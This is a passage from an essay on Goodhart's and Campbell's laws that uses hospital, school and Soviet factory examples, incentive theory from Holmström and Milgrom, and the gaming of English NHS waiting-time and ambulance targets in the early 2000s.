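In the *extremal* case, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails outside it. Hospitals where patients go home sooner after surgery may well be better, because complications keep people in bed. A minister who noticed this among hospitals with average stays of five to eight days might send patients to the hospital with the shortest average stay in the country. If that average is two days, the hospital may be sending people home before they are fit to leave. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons why the relationship can fail. The overseer may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or the world may work differently at the extreme, and there would be little sign of either problem in the old data.

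In the *causal* case, the overseer's own action makes the measure uninformative. Suppose that well-run hospitals answer complaints quickly, and a minister who notices this pays for a central office to answer every hospital's complaints within a week. Replies are now prompt everywhere, so the minister can no longer use them to tell which hospitals are well run. No hospital has cheated, and the minister may have fully understood why prompt replies used to be a good sign. The British monetary episode fits this case best, since the authorities' own reform changed what bank deposits were worth to the people who held them.

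In the *adversarial* case, someone other than the overseer has aims of their own. Sometimes the overseer creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. During Britain's 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about the effect of a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood report that in many cases patients could not book more than 48 hours ahead, which improved the figures but inconvenienced anyone who wanted a later appointment.

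In other adversarial cases, the person already has a hidden aim before the overseer measures anything, and uses knowledge of the measure to pursue it. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is the closest match to Campbell's law. The Texarkana contractors seem to be a counterexample, because their reason to teach the answers came from the payment.

Gaming can be added to the hospital example as extra points on the score. The result depends on who games and by how much:

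| What the hospitals do | Average score | Expected true quality of a hospital that scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0 | 1.5 |
| Every hospital adds 1 point | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hospitals add different amounts, 1 point on average with a standard deviation of 1, whatever their quality | 1 | 0.7 |
| Every hospital adds enough to look like one with a true quality of 3 | 3 | 0 |

Average true quality is zero in every row, so the rise in the average score does not reflect any improvement in quality. If every hospital inflates its score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and an overseer who learned the amount could subtract it. Uneven gaming does more damage because it acts like extra error in the scores. In the last row, the worst hospitals inflate their scores the most, and the scores contain no information about quality, so the best estimate for a hospital that scores 3 is that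 its quality is average.

These rows illustrate only Goodhart's claim. To illustrate Campbell's, suppose that every hospital raises its score by a point by taking nurses off the wards, which lowers true quality by 0.3. A hospital that scores 3 now has an expected quality of 0.7 instead of 1.0. The average hospital is worse than before the ministry started scoring, although the minister sees the average score rise by a point.

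### When pushing harder makes things worse

Without gaming, demanding higher scores still brings some improvement in the first example, because each extra point of score goes with half a point more of expected quality, however high the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same model, M = G plus an error, and find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normally distributed.

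Past some point, a higher score can be a sign of lower quality if huge errors in the score are more common than huge differences in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

A simpler case shows why. Keep the earlier example, without gaming, but suppose that each hospital has a 1 per cent chance of a blunder in its records, which makes its error typically ten times as large. The expected quality of a hospital then goes up with its score at first and later comes down:

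| Score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 |

A score of 6 is more likely to come from a blunder than from true quality plus ordinary error, because those two rarely add up to so much. A minister who rewards every hospital scoring above 3 will mostly reward good ones, but the single highest score in the country is probably a mistake or a fraud, since a person who invents a figure can make it as large as they like. It therefore makes sense to check the highest scores first.

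El-Mhamdi and Hoang's basic model treats a measure as the goal plus an error, and assumes the two are independent. In hospitals they may well be linked, because a failing hospital has the most to gain from gaming the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal version without that assumption. Both papers come from AI research, where the same question arises about training, but the mathematics is the same for a hospital. It can't establish how the errors are distributed in a particular set of records, and an overseer usually does not know this.

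### Shipman: would an alarm have caught him?

The family doctor Harold Shipman, who murdered patients between 1975 and 1998, is an extreme test of the adversarial case. The public inquiry into his crimes recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in general practices. A method of this kind, applied to the historical figures, would have identified him in 1988. This seems a strong argument for judging by results, because his colleagues and patients had trusted him.

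Bevan and Hood disagree, arguing that the figures from 1988 were informative because Shipman did not know that anyone would use them this way. If he had known the alarm threshold, they argue, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. There is some evidence for this, since he seems to have paused the murders at times when he had grounds to fear that people suspected him. Monitoring with a known threshold would then have missed him and put many innocent doctors under suspicion of murder. In an earlier article, *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (2004), they compare publishing every detail of a target with telling drivers when each speed camera is on and what speed triggers it.

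Their argument is convincing about detection, but it leaves out deterrence. Shipman could not easily have faked this measure, because deaths are registered. His surest way to stay under the threshold was to kill fewer people. If he had done so, the alarm would have stopped being informative to the overseer, as Goodhart's law predicts, but it would still have saved lives. Speed cameras likewise slow drivers down, at least near the camera.

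Campbell's further claim, then, would probably have been wrong about Shipman, because the pressure would have made his conduct less terrible. But it might have held for honest doctors. A family doctor who fears a murder investigation has a reason to avoid taking on frail or dying patients, much as the American heart surgeons in the last section avoided the sickest candidates for a bypass. Whether the monitoring did good overall would depend on how many doctors reacted like that, which nobody can work out from Shipman's case.

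It therefore helps an overseer to ask what the easiest way to improve the number would be. Gaming matters much less if the easiest way is to do the job better or to do less harm. The threshold for an alarm still needs to be low, because one that allows five extra deaths a year would miss a murderer who kills four people a year.

### Laws or tendencies?

Strathern's sentence is the easiest to refute, since a single target that remained a good measure would disprove it. Goodhart and Campbell made weaker claims. Testing these would require comparing measures under heavy pressure with measures under light pressure to see whether the first group is corrupted more.

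Campbell compared the vote count and the census in Chicago. People suspected the vote count despite its elaborate precautions, and trusted the census, which had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It also leans towards scandals, since people seldom write up a target that caused no trouble.

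He also gave the US cost-of-living index as a counterexample, because it already guided public decisions but seemed relatively immune to distortion. One plausible reason is that government statisticians compile it rather than the people who gain or lose by it, whereas a hospital usually keeps its own waiting list.

Some findings that seem to support the laws do not, because they do not show that the measure was good before people were judged by it. In the American job-training programme, the short-run measures did not predict how much people gained from training. But the government was already judging the centres by those measures when researchers ran the experiment, and the measures may have been just as poor before the government began using them.

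The laws can also become impossible to refute, because whenever a target causes no trouble, a believer can say that the pressure was too weak. The Spectator joked in 1986 that the Chancellor's new target for broad money was so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention to it, so the figure would doubtless become "as good as gold". A fair test would fix the stakes in advance. If people had a lot to lose and could easily manipulate the figure, but it still agreed with an independent check year after year, that would count against Goodhart's law. If the unmeasured parts of the work also held up, that would count against Campbell's.

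The regressional effect needs no such test, because it follows from arithmetic and applies to every inexact measure, even one that nobody knows about. Gaming, by contrast, depends on motive and opportunity, according to Bevan and Hood. The English studies they review found signs of it in between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations, but nobody had looked systematically, so the true share may be higher. They also suspect that gaming grows as honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, so an overseer who finds little of it in a target's first year has reason to check again in the third.

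## Choosing the measure and how much to make depend on it

A minister who expects some gaming may still decide that targets are worth having. The minister then has to choose which figures to use, how much staff should gain or lose by them, and whether to set a single pass mark or a reward that rises with every improvement. The advice from economic theory is fairly clear on each choice, but solving one problem often makes another worse.

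### When an extra measure is worth having

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, found that an overseer who already pays someone by results gains from using a second piece of information if it reveals something about that person's actions that the existing measures do not. This is now called the *informativeness principle*. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says that economists in this field consider it their most robust result.

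In symbols, let a be the agent's action, x the result and y the extra signal, and let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent chooses a. The signal y is worthless if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

for some functions g and h. The action appears only in h, and y does not appear there, so an overseer who already knows x learns nothing more about a from y. Statisticians then call x a *sufficient statistic*. For example, if x is a hospital's average waiting time and y is a clerk's rounded copy of it, y adds nothing. If nobody can split f in this way, y is worth having, however noisy it is.

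A signal can be useful even if it has nothing to do with the agent's conduct. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control, and the best contract pays him more when that part caused the failure.

A flu epidemic could play the same role for a hospital. Suppose a well-run hospital misses its winter target 10 per cent of the time in ordinary years and 70 per cent of the time in epidemics, while a badly run one misses it 50 and 90 per cent of the time. The badly run hospital is five times as likely to miss the target in an ordinary winter, but only about 1.3 times as likely in an epidemic, so a miss during an epidemic is very weak evidence of bad management. Real contracts often leave out information like this. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the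 firm*, firms often fail to adjust chief executives' bonuses for how other companies in the industry did, although a rise in the oil price helps nearly every oil company.

The principle does not measure how much a signal is worth, and it leaves out the cost of collecting one. Holmström suggests saving money by collecting the extra information only when the result is bad enough, or by checking at random. According to teaching slides from Duke University (2025), an extra signal can never make a contract worse because the overseer can always ignore it, though a minister can do so less easily once newspapers have the figure.

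A bigger difficulty for the minister is that Holmström's overseer knows how likely each result is under each action. A minister who does not know what good surgery looks like cannot say how it would show up in the figures, and so may not recognise which signals are informative. The 1979 model also treats effort as a single quantity, so any evidence of more effort is a good sign. But surgeons have several tasks, and evidence that they are working harder at one may mean that they are neglecting another.

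### Dials and tin openers

Carter, Day and Klein, in *How Organisations Measure Success*, studied performance indicators in government departments and private businesses. They compared a few indicators to dials, such as a petrol gauge, which a driver can read and act on. They compared most to tin openers, because these indicators only show people where to start asking questions.

A change in a hospital's readmission rate is a reason to investigate, because it can have several causes. If the rate rises from 6 to 9 per cent, the surgeons may have become careless, or the patients may be sicker than last year's. The hospital may even have improved, if it now saves patients who would previously have died but are frail enough to need readmission. An overseer who fines the hospital for the rise is treating the rate as a direct measure of the quality of care. Sending somebody to look at the patients'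 notes would follow Holmström's advice to collect more information when the result is bad.

Bevan and Hood use the distinction to divide up an organisation's work. Some of the work the government has made a priority has good measures, some has only poor ones, and some has no usable data. The rest of the work is outside the priorities. In an emergency department, the time at which a patient leaves might be well measured. Deaths within 30 days would be a poor measure of the department's skill, because they depend heavily on how ill patients were when they arrived. There may be no data on whether a doctor was right to reassure a patient with a headache and send him home. Training junior doctors might be outside the priorities.

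An overseer who rewards only what the dials show, meaning the measures that can be read directly as good or bad performance, leaves out the rest of the work. Adding the tin openers, which only show where to investigate, covers more of it, but the overseer will then punish some good departments and pass some bad ones. Combining a tin opener with other figures, as the English star ratings did with about 50 kinds of target, makes it even harder to use properly because the single score looks like a dial.

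### How a bonus can produce more work and no benefit

Suppose the minister has a good measure of speed but none of care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding speed can then be worse than offering no reward, even though patients do want faster treatment.

In their model, staff divide their attention between two kinds of work. They are happy to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and beyond that each further hour is a growing burden. Only the total matters to them, so without a bonus they don't mind how they split their time and will do as the overseer asks. The overseer can measure one kind of work, perhaps with some error, and pays

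w = αx + β

where x is measured performance, β is the fixed part of the wage and α is the strength of the bonus. Both kinds of work are valuable, and if staff do none of the unmeasured kind, the whole job is worth nothing.

Suppose a hospital team willingly works 40 hours a week, and the public gains √(s × c) when the team spends s hours on speed and c hours on care. With no bonus, the minister asks the team to split its time evenly, and the public gains √(20 × 20) = 20.

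Now the minister offers a bonus for speed that is large enough to get the team to work 50 hours. An hour of care is as tiring as an hour of speed and earns nothing extra, so the team spends all 50 hours on speed. The public gains √(50 × 0) = 0, even though the minister's measure of speed has risen from 20 to 50.

Even if the bonus were only a penny an hour, the team would spend all its time on speed, while working barely more than 40 hours. A penalty for speed would push all the work into care, and the public would again gain nothing. The best value of α is therefore zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds in their model even if staff do not mind risk. It also holds if the minister can measure speed perfectly. Under the informativeness principle, the minister should use such a good measure, but the principle does not account for a second task that loses whatever attention the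 first one gains.

Soviet planners had this problem across a whole economy. Bevan and Hood call it *output distortion*, meaning that managers meet a target while neglecting important things that nobody measures. Soviet factories often neglected quality, and historians have widely described this as a problem from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

### Conscience, and a measure of care

Real doctors and nurses are unlikely to drop care completely for a small bonus, so suppose the team insists on a minimum number of hours of care whatever the minister pays for. To compare the results, count everything in units of the public's gain, and let a week of T hours, where T is more than 40, impose a burden of (T − 40)²/20 on the team. A bonus of 1 per hour then produces the 50-hour week of the example, at a burden of 5. The comparison leaves out the bonus itself, because it only moves money from the ministry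 to the team.

| Arrangement | Hours on speed | Hours on care | Public's gain | Burden on staff | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bonus of 1 for speed | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Bonus of 1 for speed, staff insist on 10 hours of care | 40 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Bonus of 1 for speed, staff insist on 20 hours of care | 30 | 20 | 24.5 | 5 | 19.5 |
| Bonus of 0.45 for speed, staff insist on 20 hours of care | 24.5 | 20 | 22.1 | 1.0 | 21.1 |
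| Bonus of 0.5 for speed and for care | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1.25 | 21.25 |

If staff protect care firmly enough, a weak bonus for speed does better than a strong one or none. But the minister would be relying on the staff's conscience, which the bonus may weaken. Bevan and Hood cite the public services scholar Julian Le Grand, who argues that rewarding people for the right numbers can turn "knights" into "knaves". If the team's minimum fell from 20 hours of care to 10, the net gain from the strong bonus would fall from 19.5 to 15, and the minister would see only that speed had risen again.

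Measuring care as well gives the best result in the table. When an hour of care earns as much as an hour of speed, staff again have no reason to prefer either and will split their time as the minister asks. The two rates have to match, though, because in this model staff spend all their time on whichever task pays more.

In practice, luck strongly affects most measures of care. Tying pay to one would make staff's income uncertain, and people who dislike risk want higher wages in return. The minister would have to keep the reward for care weak, and therefore the reward for speed as well, so that staff don't neglect care to work faster. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that an overseer should reward a task less strongly when the other tasks competing for the same attention are hard to measure.

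Tasks do not always compete, and a more general version of the model allows for this. When speed is measurable and care is not, the best bonus for speed is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + risk)

B₁ is the value of one more hour spent on speed, B₂ is the value of one more hour spent on care, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours of care that each extra hour on speed displaces. The risk term grows with the error in the measure and with how much staff dislike uncertain pay. If both hours are worth 1 and an hour on speed displaces 0.6 hours of care, the top line is 0.4. If working on speed makes care easier, perhaps because tidier notes help with both, C₁₂ is negative and the top line is more than 1. So before setting a bonus for speed, it is worth finding out what staff would do less of to go faster.

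### How strong are rewards in practice?

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why firms so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. In one of their examples, contracts for commercial buildings often reward builders for finishing on time or penalize them for finishing late, but contracts for altering a home rarely do, although delays can be miserable for the owner. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder cannot save time by doing it badly. They admit that it is also plausible that home contracts lack these terms because homeowners keep changing the design.

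Fast-food restaurants are a cleaner comparison because they are so alike. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. On this theory, franchisees have a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because they also own that value, whereas a manager with a strong sales bonus might let the restaurant deteriorate. These cases fit the model but do not test it against other explanations.

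Incentives can be strong even when bonuses are weak, since a promotion can depend on a superior's general opinion of someone's work. Theorists are still trying to explain why employers rely so heavily on careers and so little on performance pay, most recently Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025) in *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*. In the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from narrow models of pay for performance to ones in which firms also make extensive use of non-financial instruments. But a minister would again have to rely on other experts to decide which surgeons deserve promotion.

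The minister could also divide tasks between jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an overseer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with a strong reward, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with a weak one. A hospital could reward its booking office for filling every slot in the operating theatre and pay its surgeons a flat salary. But it can't make one surgeon responsible for the speed of an operation and another for the care taken.

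The argument also applies to incentives other than money. A manager who will be sacked for missing a target has a strong incentive to meet it even on a fixed salary, and is likely to pass the pressure on to staff.

### A pass mark or a sliding scale

Many public targets are pass marks, which an organisation either reaches or misses. This creates *threshold effects*, because extra effort changes the result only when the organisation is close to the mark.

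Suppose a school is judged by how many pupils score at least 60 on a test. Each pupil's score varies around an expected score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and extra lessons would raise any pupil's expected score by 5 points.

| Expected score without lessons | Chance of passing without lessons | Chance of passing with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | almost 0% | 0.1% |
| 58 | 34% | 73% |
| 75 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

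All three pupils would learn the same amount, but only the middle one would noticeably improve the school's figures. On a sliding scale, such as the average score, each would improve the figures equally.

Neal and Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). In 2002 American schools became accountable, under the federal No Child Left Behind Act, for the share of pupils who reached a standard called proficiency. The two economists compared fifth-graders tested that year with those tested in 2001, when less depended on the same test. They used each child's third-grade scores to estimate how the child would have scored without the reform, and sorted the children into ten groups from weakest to strongest.

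Children in the middle groups did better than expected in reading and mathematics by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The weakest fifth did not gain in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest children was mixed. The city's earlier reform, in 1996, had also helped children in the middle but not the weakest. The standards differed between grades and years, and attention seemed to move towards the children near whichever standard applied.

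This is good evidence that a pass mark directs effort, though it comes from one city and compares different children in different years. It is weaker evidence of harm, since the weakest children were mainly found to have missed out on other children's gains, and did not clearly fall back. A VoxEU column on the findings pointed out the irony that supporters of the reforms wanted to bring business practices into schools while economists were trying to explain why businesses so rarely tied pay to objective measures.

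Bevan and Hood point out that threshold effects can also make good performers worse, because an organisation comfortably ahead of a target has a reason to let its performance slip back towards it. Suppose the limit for an operation is six months. One hospital treats almost everybody within two months, but three patients wait seven. Another keeps every patient waiting five months and three weeks. The second hospital passes and the first does not, although most patients would much rather go to the first.

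Holmstrom and Milgrom gave a theoretical reason to prefer a sliding scale in an earlier paper. Under the paper's assumptions, if staff can see during the year how well they are doing, the best scheme pays the same for each extra unit. With an annual pass mark, a factory that has reached its target by October can relax, and one that has no chance of reaching it can give up.

Pass marks are easy to explain, and Holmström thought yes-or-no rules might be popular partly because they are easy to administer. Pass marks also make sense where danger rises sharply at the line. If a drug is toxic above a certain dose, it doesn't matter if doctors' doses cluster just below it. With waiting times or reading, there is usually no such sharp change, so a patient seen a day after the limit has lost little more than one seen a day before.

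### When a good year makes the next one harder

An overseer also has to decide how high to set the target. Basing it on what the organisation managed last year gives the organisation a reason to hold back, because a good result raises the next target. Soviet planners set targets this way, and factory directors learned to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove as saying that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent "but never 125 per cent".

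Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the choice such a director faces. Higher output earns the director more now but raises later targets, and the resulting temptation to hold back is called the *ratchet effect*. Suppose a factory can make 125 tonnes a year, its first plan is for 100, and the director gets 10 roubles for each tonne above the plan. Each later plan equals the previous year's output.

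A director who makes 125 tonnes at once earns 250 roubles in the first year. The plan then rises to 125, which is all the factory can make, so there are no more bonuses. A director who makes 105 tonnes, then 110, 115, 120 and 125, earns 50 roubles a year for five years, which is also 250. Holding back delays the bonuses but does not reduce them, and it leaves some slack in case a machine breaks down. But the country gets 575 tonnes over the five years instead of 625.

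A director who expects to leave after the first year has no reason to hold back. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this idea to look for ratchet effects in schools. North Carolina set school targets that took account of pupils' earlier scores. This is fairer to schools with weak pupils, but a school that teaches a child very well this year faces a harder target for that child next year, unless the child is about to leave. Schools cover different ranges of grades, so some have fewer years ahead with a given pupil. Macartney found that these schools held back less, as the theory predicts. Most of the effect came from reduced effort, and a smaller part from moving teachers between classes.

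It is less certain how common ratchet effects are elsewhere. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found large ones in an experiment, but they almost disappeared when there was competition in the labour market. A minister with one national health service may not be able to rely on such competition. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020), a study of senior managers, showed that tests used in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where there is none.

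Overseers who cannot follow the work are the most tempted to ratchet, which means raising the target after a good result. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole start from the fact that a firm knows more than the planner about what it could produce, and that the planner revises the scheme as the firm's performance reveals more. An engineer might be able to inspect a factory and see that it could make 125 tonnes. A planner without that knowledge has to learn it from the output, which gives the factory's director a reason to hide the capacity by producing less. The planner could promise not to use what the output reveals, but it would be hard to leave the target at 100 tonnes after a year in which the factory made 125.

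Overseers can also game their own targets by setting ones that are relatively easy to meet. Bevan and Hood mention a claim that this happened with some of the British government's spending targets after 1998. A government that has to publish its results has a reason to pick levels it expects to reach.

### Why curing one effect worsens the other

Suppose three hospitals treat 70, 89 and 98 per cent of their patients on time. A common target of 90 per cent does little for the first, which has no hope of reaching it, and lets the third slip by 8 points. Only the second has much reason to try harder. A minister could reduce this threshold effect by asking each hospital to do one point better than last year, which would set the targets at 71, 90 and 99. Every hospital would then be close to its target, but each would also know that any improvement will raise next year's target. Returning to a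 common target would remove most of this ratchet effect but restore the threshold effect. Bevan and Hood describe this trade-off in general terms. It arises because a target close to each organisation's own level must be based on information about that level, which the organisation can influence.

To postpone the ratchet, the minister could fix each hospital's target for several years, but hospitals would still hold back as the next review approached. The minister could also base each hospital's target on how similar hospitals did. A hospital's own good year would then hardly affect its target, and the effect of an epidemic that hit all of them would cancel out, as the informativeness principle recommends. This works only if the hospitals really are similar and do not agree among themselves to go slow. A sliding scale with one rate for everybody avoids both effects, but it pays the best hospital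 for results it would have achieved anyway, and a strong rate still draws attention away from unmeasured care.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only what the dials show | They cover most of what matters | Staff neglect the rest |
| Use tin openers to start an inquiry | Somebody competent can follow it up | Inquiries cost time and need experts |
| Strong reward | The overseer can measure all the important tasks well | More work on the wrong task |
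| Weak reward or none | Important work is unmeasured and staff are willing to do it | Little pressure on poor performers |
| Pass mark | The line marks a real change in danger or value | Effort goes to cases near the line |
| Sliding scale | Each improvement is worth about the same | Paying for results that would have come anyway |
| Common target | Organisations start from similar levels | Hopeless for some and too easy for others |
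| Target based on own past results | Starting levels differ widely and managers move on soon | Managers who stay hold back |

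## The English hospital targets and what they did to behaviour

When the British government set targets for English hospitals in the early 2000s, it made several of the riskier choices. It used pass marks, applied the same ones to hospitals that started from very different levels, and made a lot depend on meeting them. Earlier governments had given hospital managers more power over doctors in the 1980s and told hospitals to compete with one another in the 1990s, but ministers kept stepping in to stop competition from destabilising a hospital. According to Bevan and Hood, the Labour government that took office in 1997 wanted a form of control that did not rely on money moving between competing hospitals.

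### Stars, sackings and a war room

The Treasury and the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit both watched the results. From 1998 the Treasury attached targets to each department's budget, including about ten for health. From 2001 the Delivery Unit, which worked directly for Tony Blair, monitored a shorter list that included two or three health targets. Bevan and Hood call the unit's monitoring a "war room" approach.

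The pressure on individual hospitals came mainly from *star ratings*. From 2001 every trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other NHS services) received a published rating each year, from zero to three stars. By the middle of the decade the ratings covered about 600 organisations. Each rating combined a few "key targets" with a wider set of other indicators, about 50 kinds of target in all. Managers with good results could expect to keep their jobs and face less inspection, while those with bad results faced public shaming and a higher risk of being sacked. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

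A small slip could sharply lower a hospital's rating. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2004), one MP complained that the Leicester hospitals had dropped from two stars to none because of an administrative error and a couple of emergency cases over the limit. He said the limit was an absolute number, even though the emergency department was very large.

Three targets mattered most for what followed:

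- **Planned treatment.** In 2001, according to BBC News, the longest permitted wait for an operation was 18 months. The government cut it to 12 months by the end of March 2003 and 9 months by the end of March 2004, and planned to reach 6 months in 2005.
- **Emergency departments.** In 2000 the government promised that by December 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in one, from arriving to going home, moving to a ward or transferring elsewhere. Earlier targets had covered only the wait for a first contact with a doctor or nurse, which a hospital could shorten without getting anyone home sooner.
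- **Ambulances.** Since 1996, crews had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. This became a key target in the star ratings for 2002–03.

The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) describes how the government pushed hospitals towards the four-hour target. Star ratings depended partly on dealing with 90 per cent of patients within four hours by March 2003. From March 2004 a trust that kept improving could also earn up to £500,000 over a year. By July, 107 trusts had earned a total of £17.4 million, which they could spend only on capital projects. Doctors objected that a few patients needed longer than four hours in an emergency department for good medical reasons. In December 2003 the government agreed and lowered the final target from 100 to 98 per cent.

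### The improvement

The reported figures improved dramatically:

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission | About 42,000 people had waited that long in March 2001 | Almost nobody in March 2003 |
| Nobody spends over 4 hours in an emergency department | 23% of patients did in 2002 | 5.3% in April to June 2004 |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000 | The worst trust managed almost 70% in 2002–03 |

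The first starting figure comes from the National Audit Office's *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS*. All the figures are as reported, and some trusts altered their records.

The coverage of the emergency figures also changed. Until spring 2003 they included only the major departments, and after that they included smaller units too, such as those for minor injuries, where people seldom wait long. The major departments received about 12.7 million of roughly 15 million visits in 2003–04. Even if nobody at the smaller units had stayed over four hours, the share of visits to major departments that lasted that long would have been only about 6 or 7 per cent, so most of the improvement was not due to the change in coverage.

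The ambulance target did not change, but some trusts that had missed it by a wide margin for years improved sharply once their star rating depended on it. This suggests that the consequences attached to the target caused most of the improvement, although some of it came from false response times.

Much of the change in emergency departments was real. Staff used to see everybody in order of medical priority, so people with minor problems often waited longest. Many departments gave these patients a separate queue with its own staff, and sped up scans and blood tests. The National Audit Office found that many of the changes cost relatively little, and that senior managers were paying more attention to emergency departments, which they had traditionally neglected. At St Thomas' Hospital in London, complaints from emergency patients fell by half as the share dealt with within four hours rose from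 under 60 to over 90 per cent.

Sicker patients gained less. In 2004, 23 per cent of patients who needed a hospital bed still spent more than four hours in the emergency department, as did about a third of those with mental health problems. So did 18 per cent of people aged 75 and over, compared with 2.4 per cent of children under 14. This difference is not necessarily due to gaming. A patient with a sprained wrist had been waiting for no good reason, but an 80-year-old with pneumonia needs a free ward bed, which an emergency department cannot provide by itself.

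People who worked under the targets were less hostile to them than the newspapers were. Tony Wright, who chaired a parliamentary committee on targets, told MPs in the Hansard debate that almost none of its witnesses had wanted to abolish the targets, and that they kept using the word "focus". Another member recalled junior and middle-ranking staff telling the committee that their seniors were too afraid to challenge the system.

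### Meeting the number without the purpose

Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Time in the ambulance didn't count towards the four-hour target, so the department's figures improved even though patients waited just as long. The waiting ambulances couldn't answer other calls, which made the ambulance service's eight-minute target harder to reach. Bevan and Hood think this may have delayed help for other seriously ill people, and cite a newspaper report about a teenage boy who died after waiting two hours for an ambulance.

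Other hospitals relabelled things to meet a target. Under a separate target, nobody was supposed to wait more than 12 hours for a bed once a doctor had decided to admit them. At one trust, inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and called them "beds".

The star ratings used performance in a short period in March 2003, so hospitals also had a reason to make a special effort for that period. Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, found that many brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations. In the National Audit Office's data, performance rose sharply at almost every trust and then fell slightly, but the average stayed about 8 per cent above its earlier level. The special effort therefore explains the peak but not the lasting improvement.

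Extra staff helped emergency patients that month, even if they made the hospital look better than it usually was. Cancelling operations also helped emergency patients, but it harmed the patients whose operations were cancelled. The National Audit Office looked for a lasting trade-off between the two groups and did not find one. Trusts that did well on the four-hour target also tended, weakly, to do well on cancelled operations. But well-run hospitals probably do better on both, which could hide a trade-off within each hospital.

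Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, which they could meet more easily by concentrating on towns. If 80 of every 100 such calls come from a town and 20 from villages, a service that reaches 76 of the town calls in time and none of the village calls has met the target. Inspectors heard strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns. This might even save more lives in total, because more people live in towns, but the target gave services a reason to do it whether or not it saved lives. In some places the rules for grading calls also led crews to give patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases that fell into the top category.

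Waiting-time limits can conflict with medical priority in the same way, since the patient closest to the limit is often not the sickest. Public Finance's *Waiting time targets put before urgent operations* repeats two examples that the National Audit Office gave in 2001. One hospital gave a routine vasectomy priority over urgent surgery for a bladder tumour, and another treated a patient with a non-urgent sinus problem before more serious cases.

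Many of these tactics, like the family doctors' refusal to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, required no false records. An auditor who checked the times would have found them correct.

### The eye patients whom the target left out

The most serious documented harm happened at an eye hospital in Bristol. The target there covered the wait for a first outpatient appointment but not for follow-up appointments, at which doctors check whether a disease such as glaucoma is getting worse. The hospital met its target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to its incident forms, 25 patients lost vision as a result over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

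This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an overseer rewards one of two tasks that compete for the same hours. New and follow-up patients needed the same doctors and rooms, but only new patients counted towards the target. According to the Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2016), follow-up patients are eight to nine times as likely as new patients to have a condition that could blind them. If 1 in 100 new patients has such a condition, a clinic that gives 100 follow-up slots to new patients speeds up care for one person at risk of blindness and delays it for about eight.

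Press reports soon exaggerated the evidence, which came from one hospital and relied on the judgement of the staff who filled in the forms about what had caused the loss of sight. Wright told MPs that within a day of his committee's report, the number of people the press said had been blinded rose from tens to hundreds, and then to thousands. He apologised publicly to the hospital's medical director.

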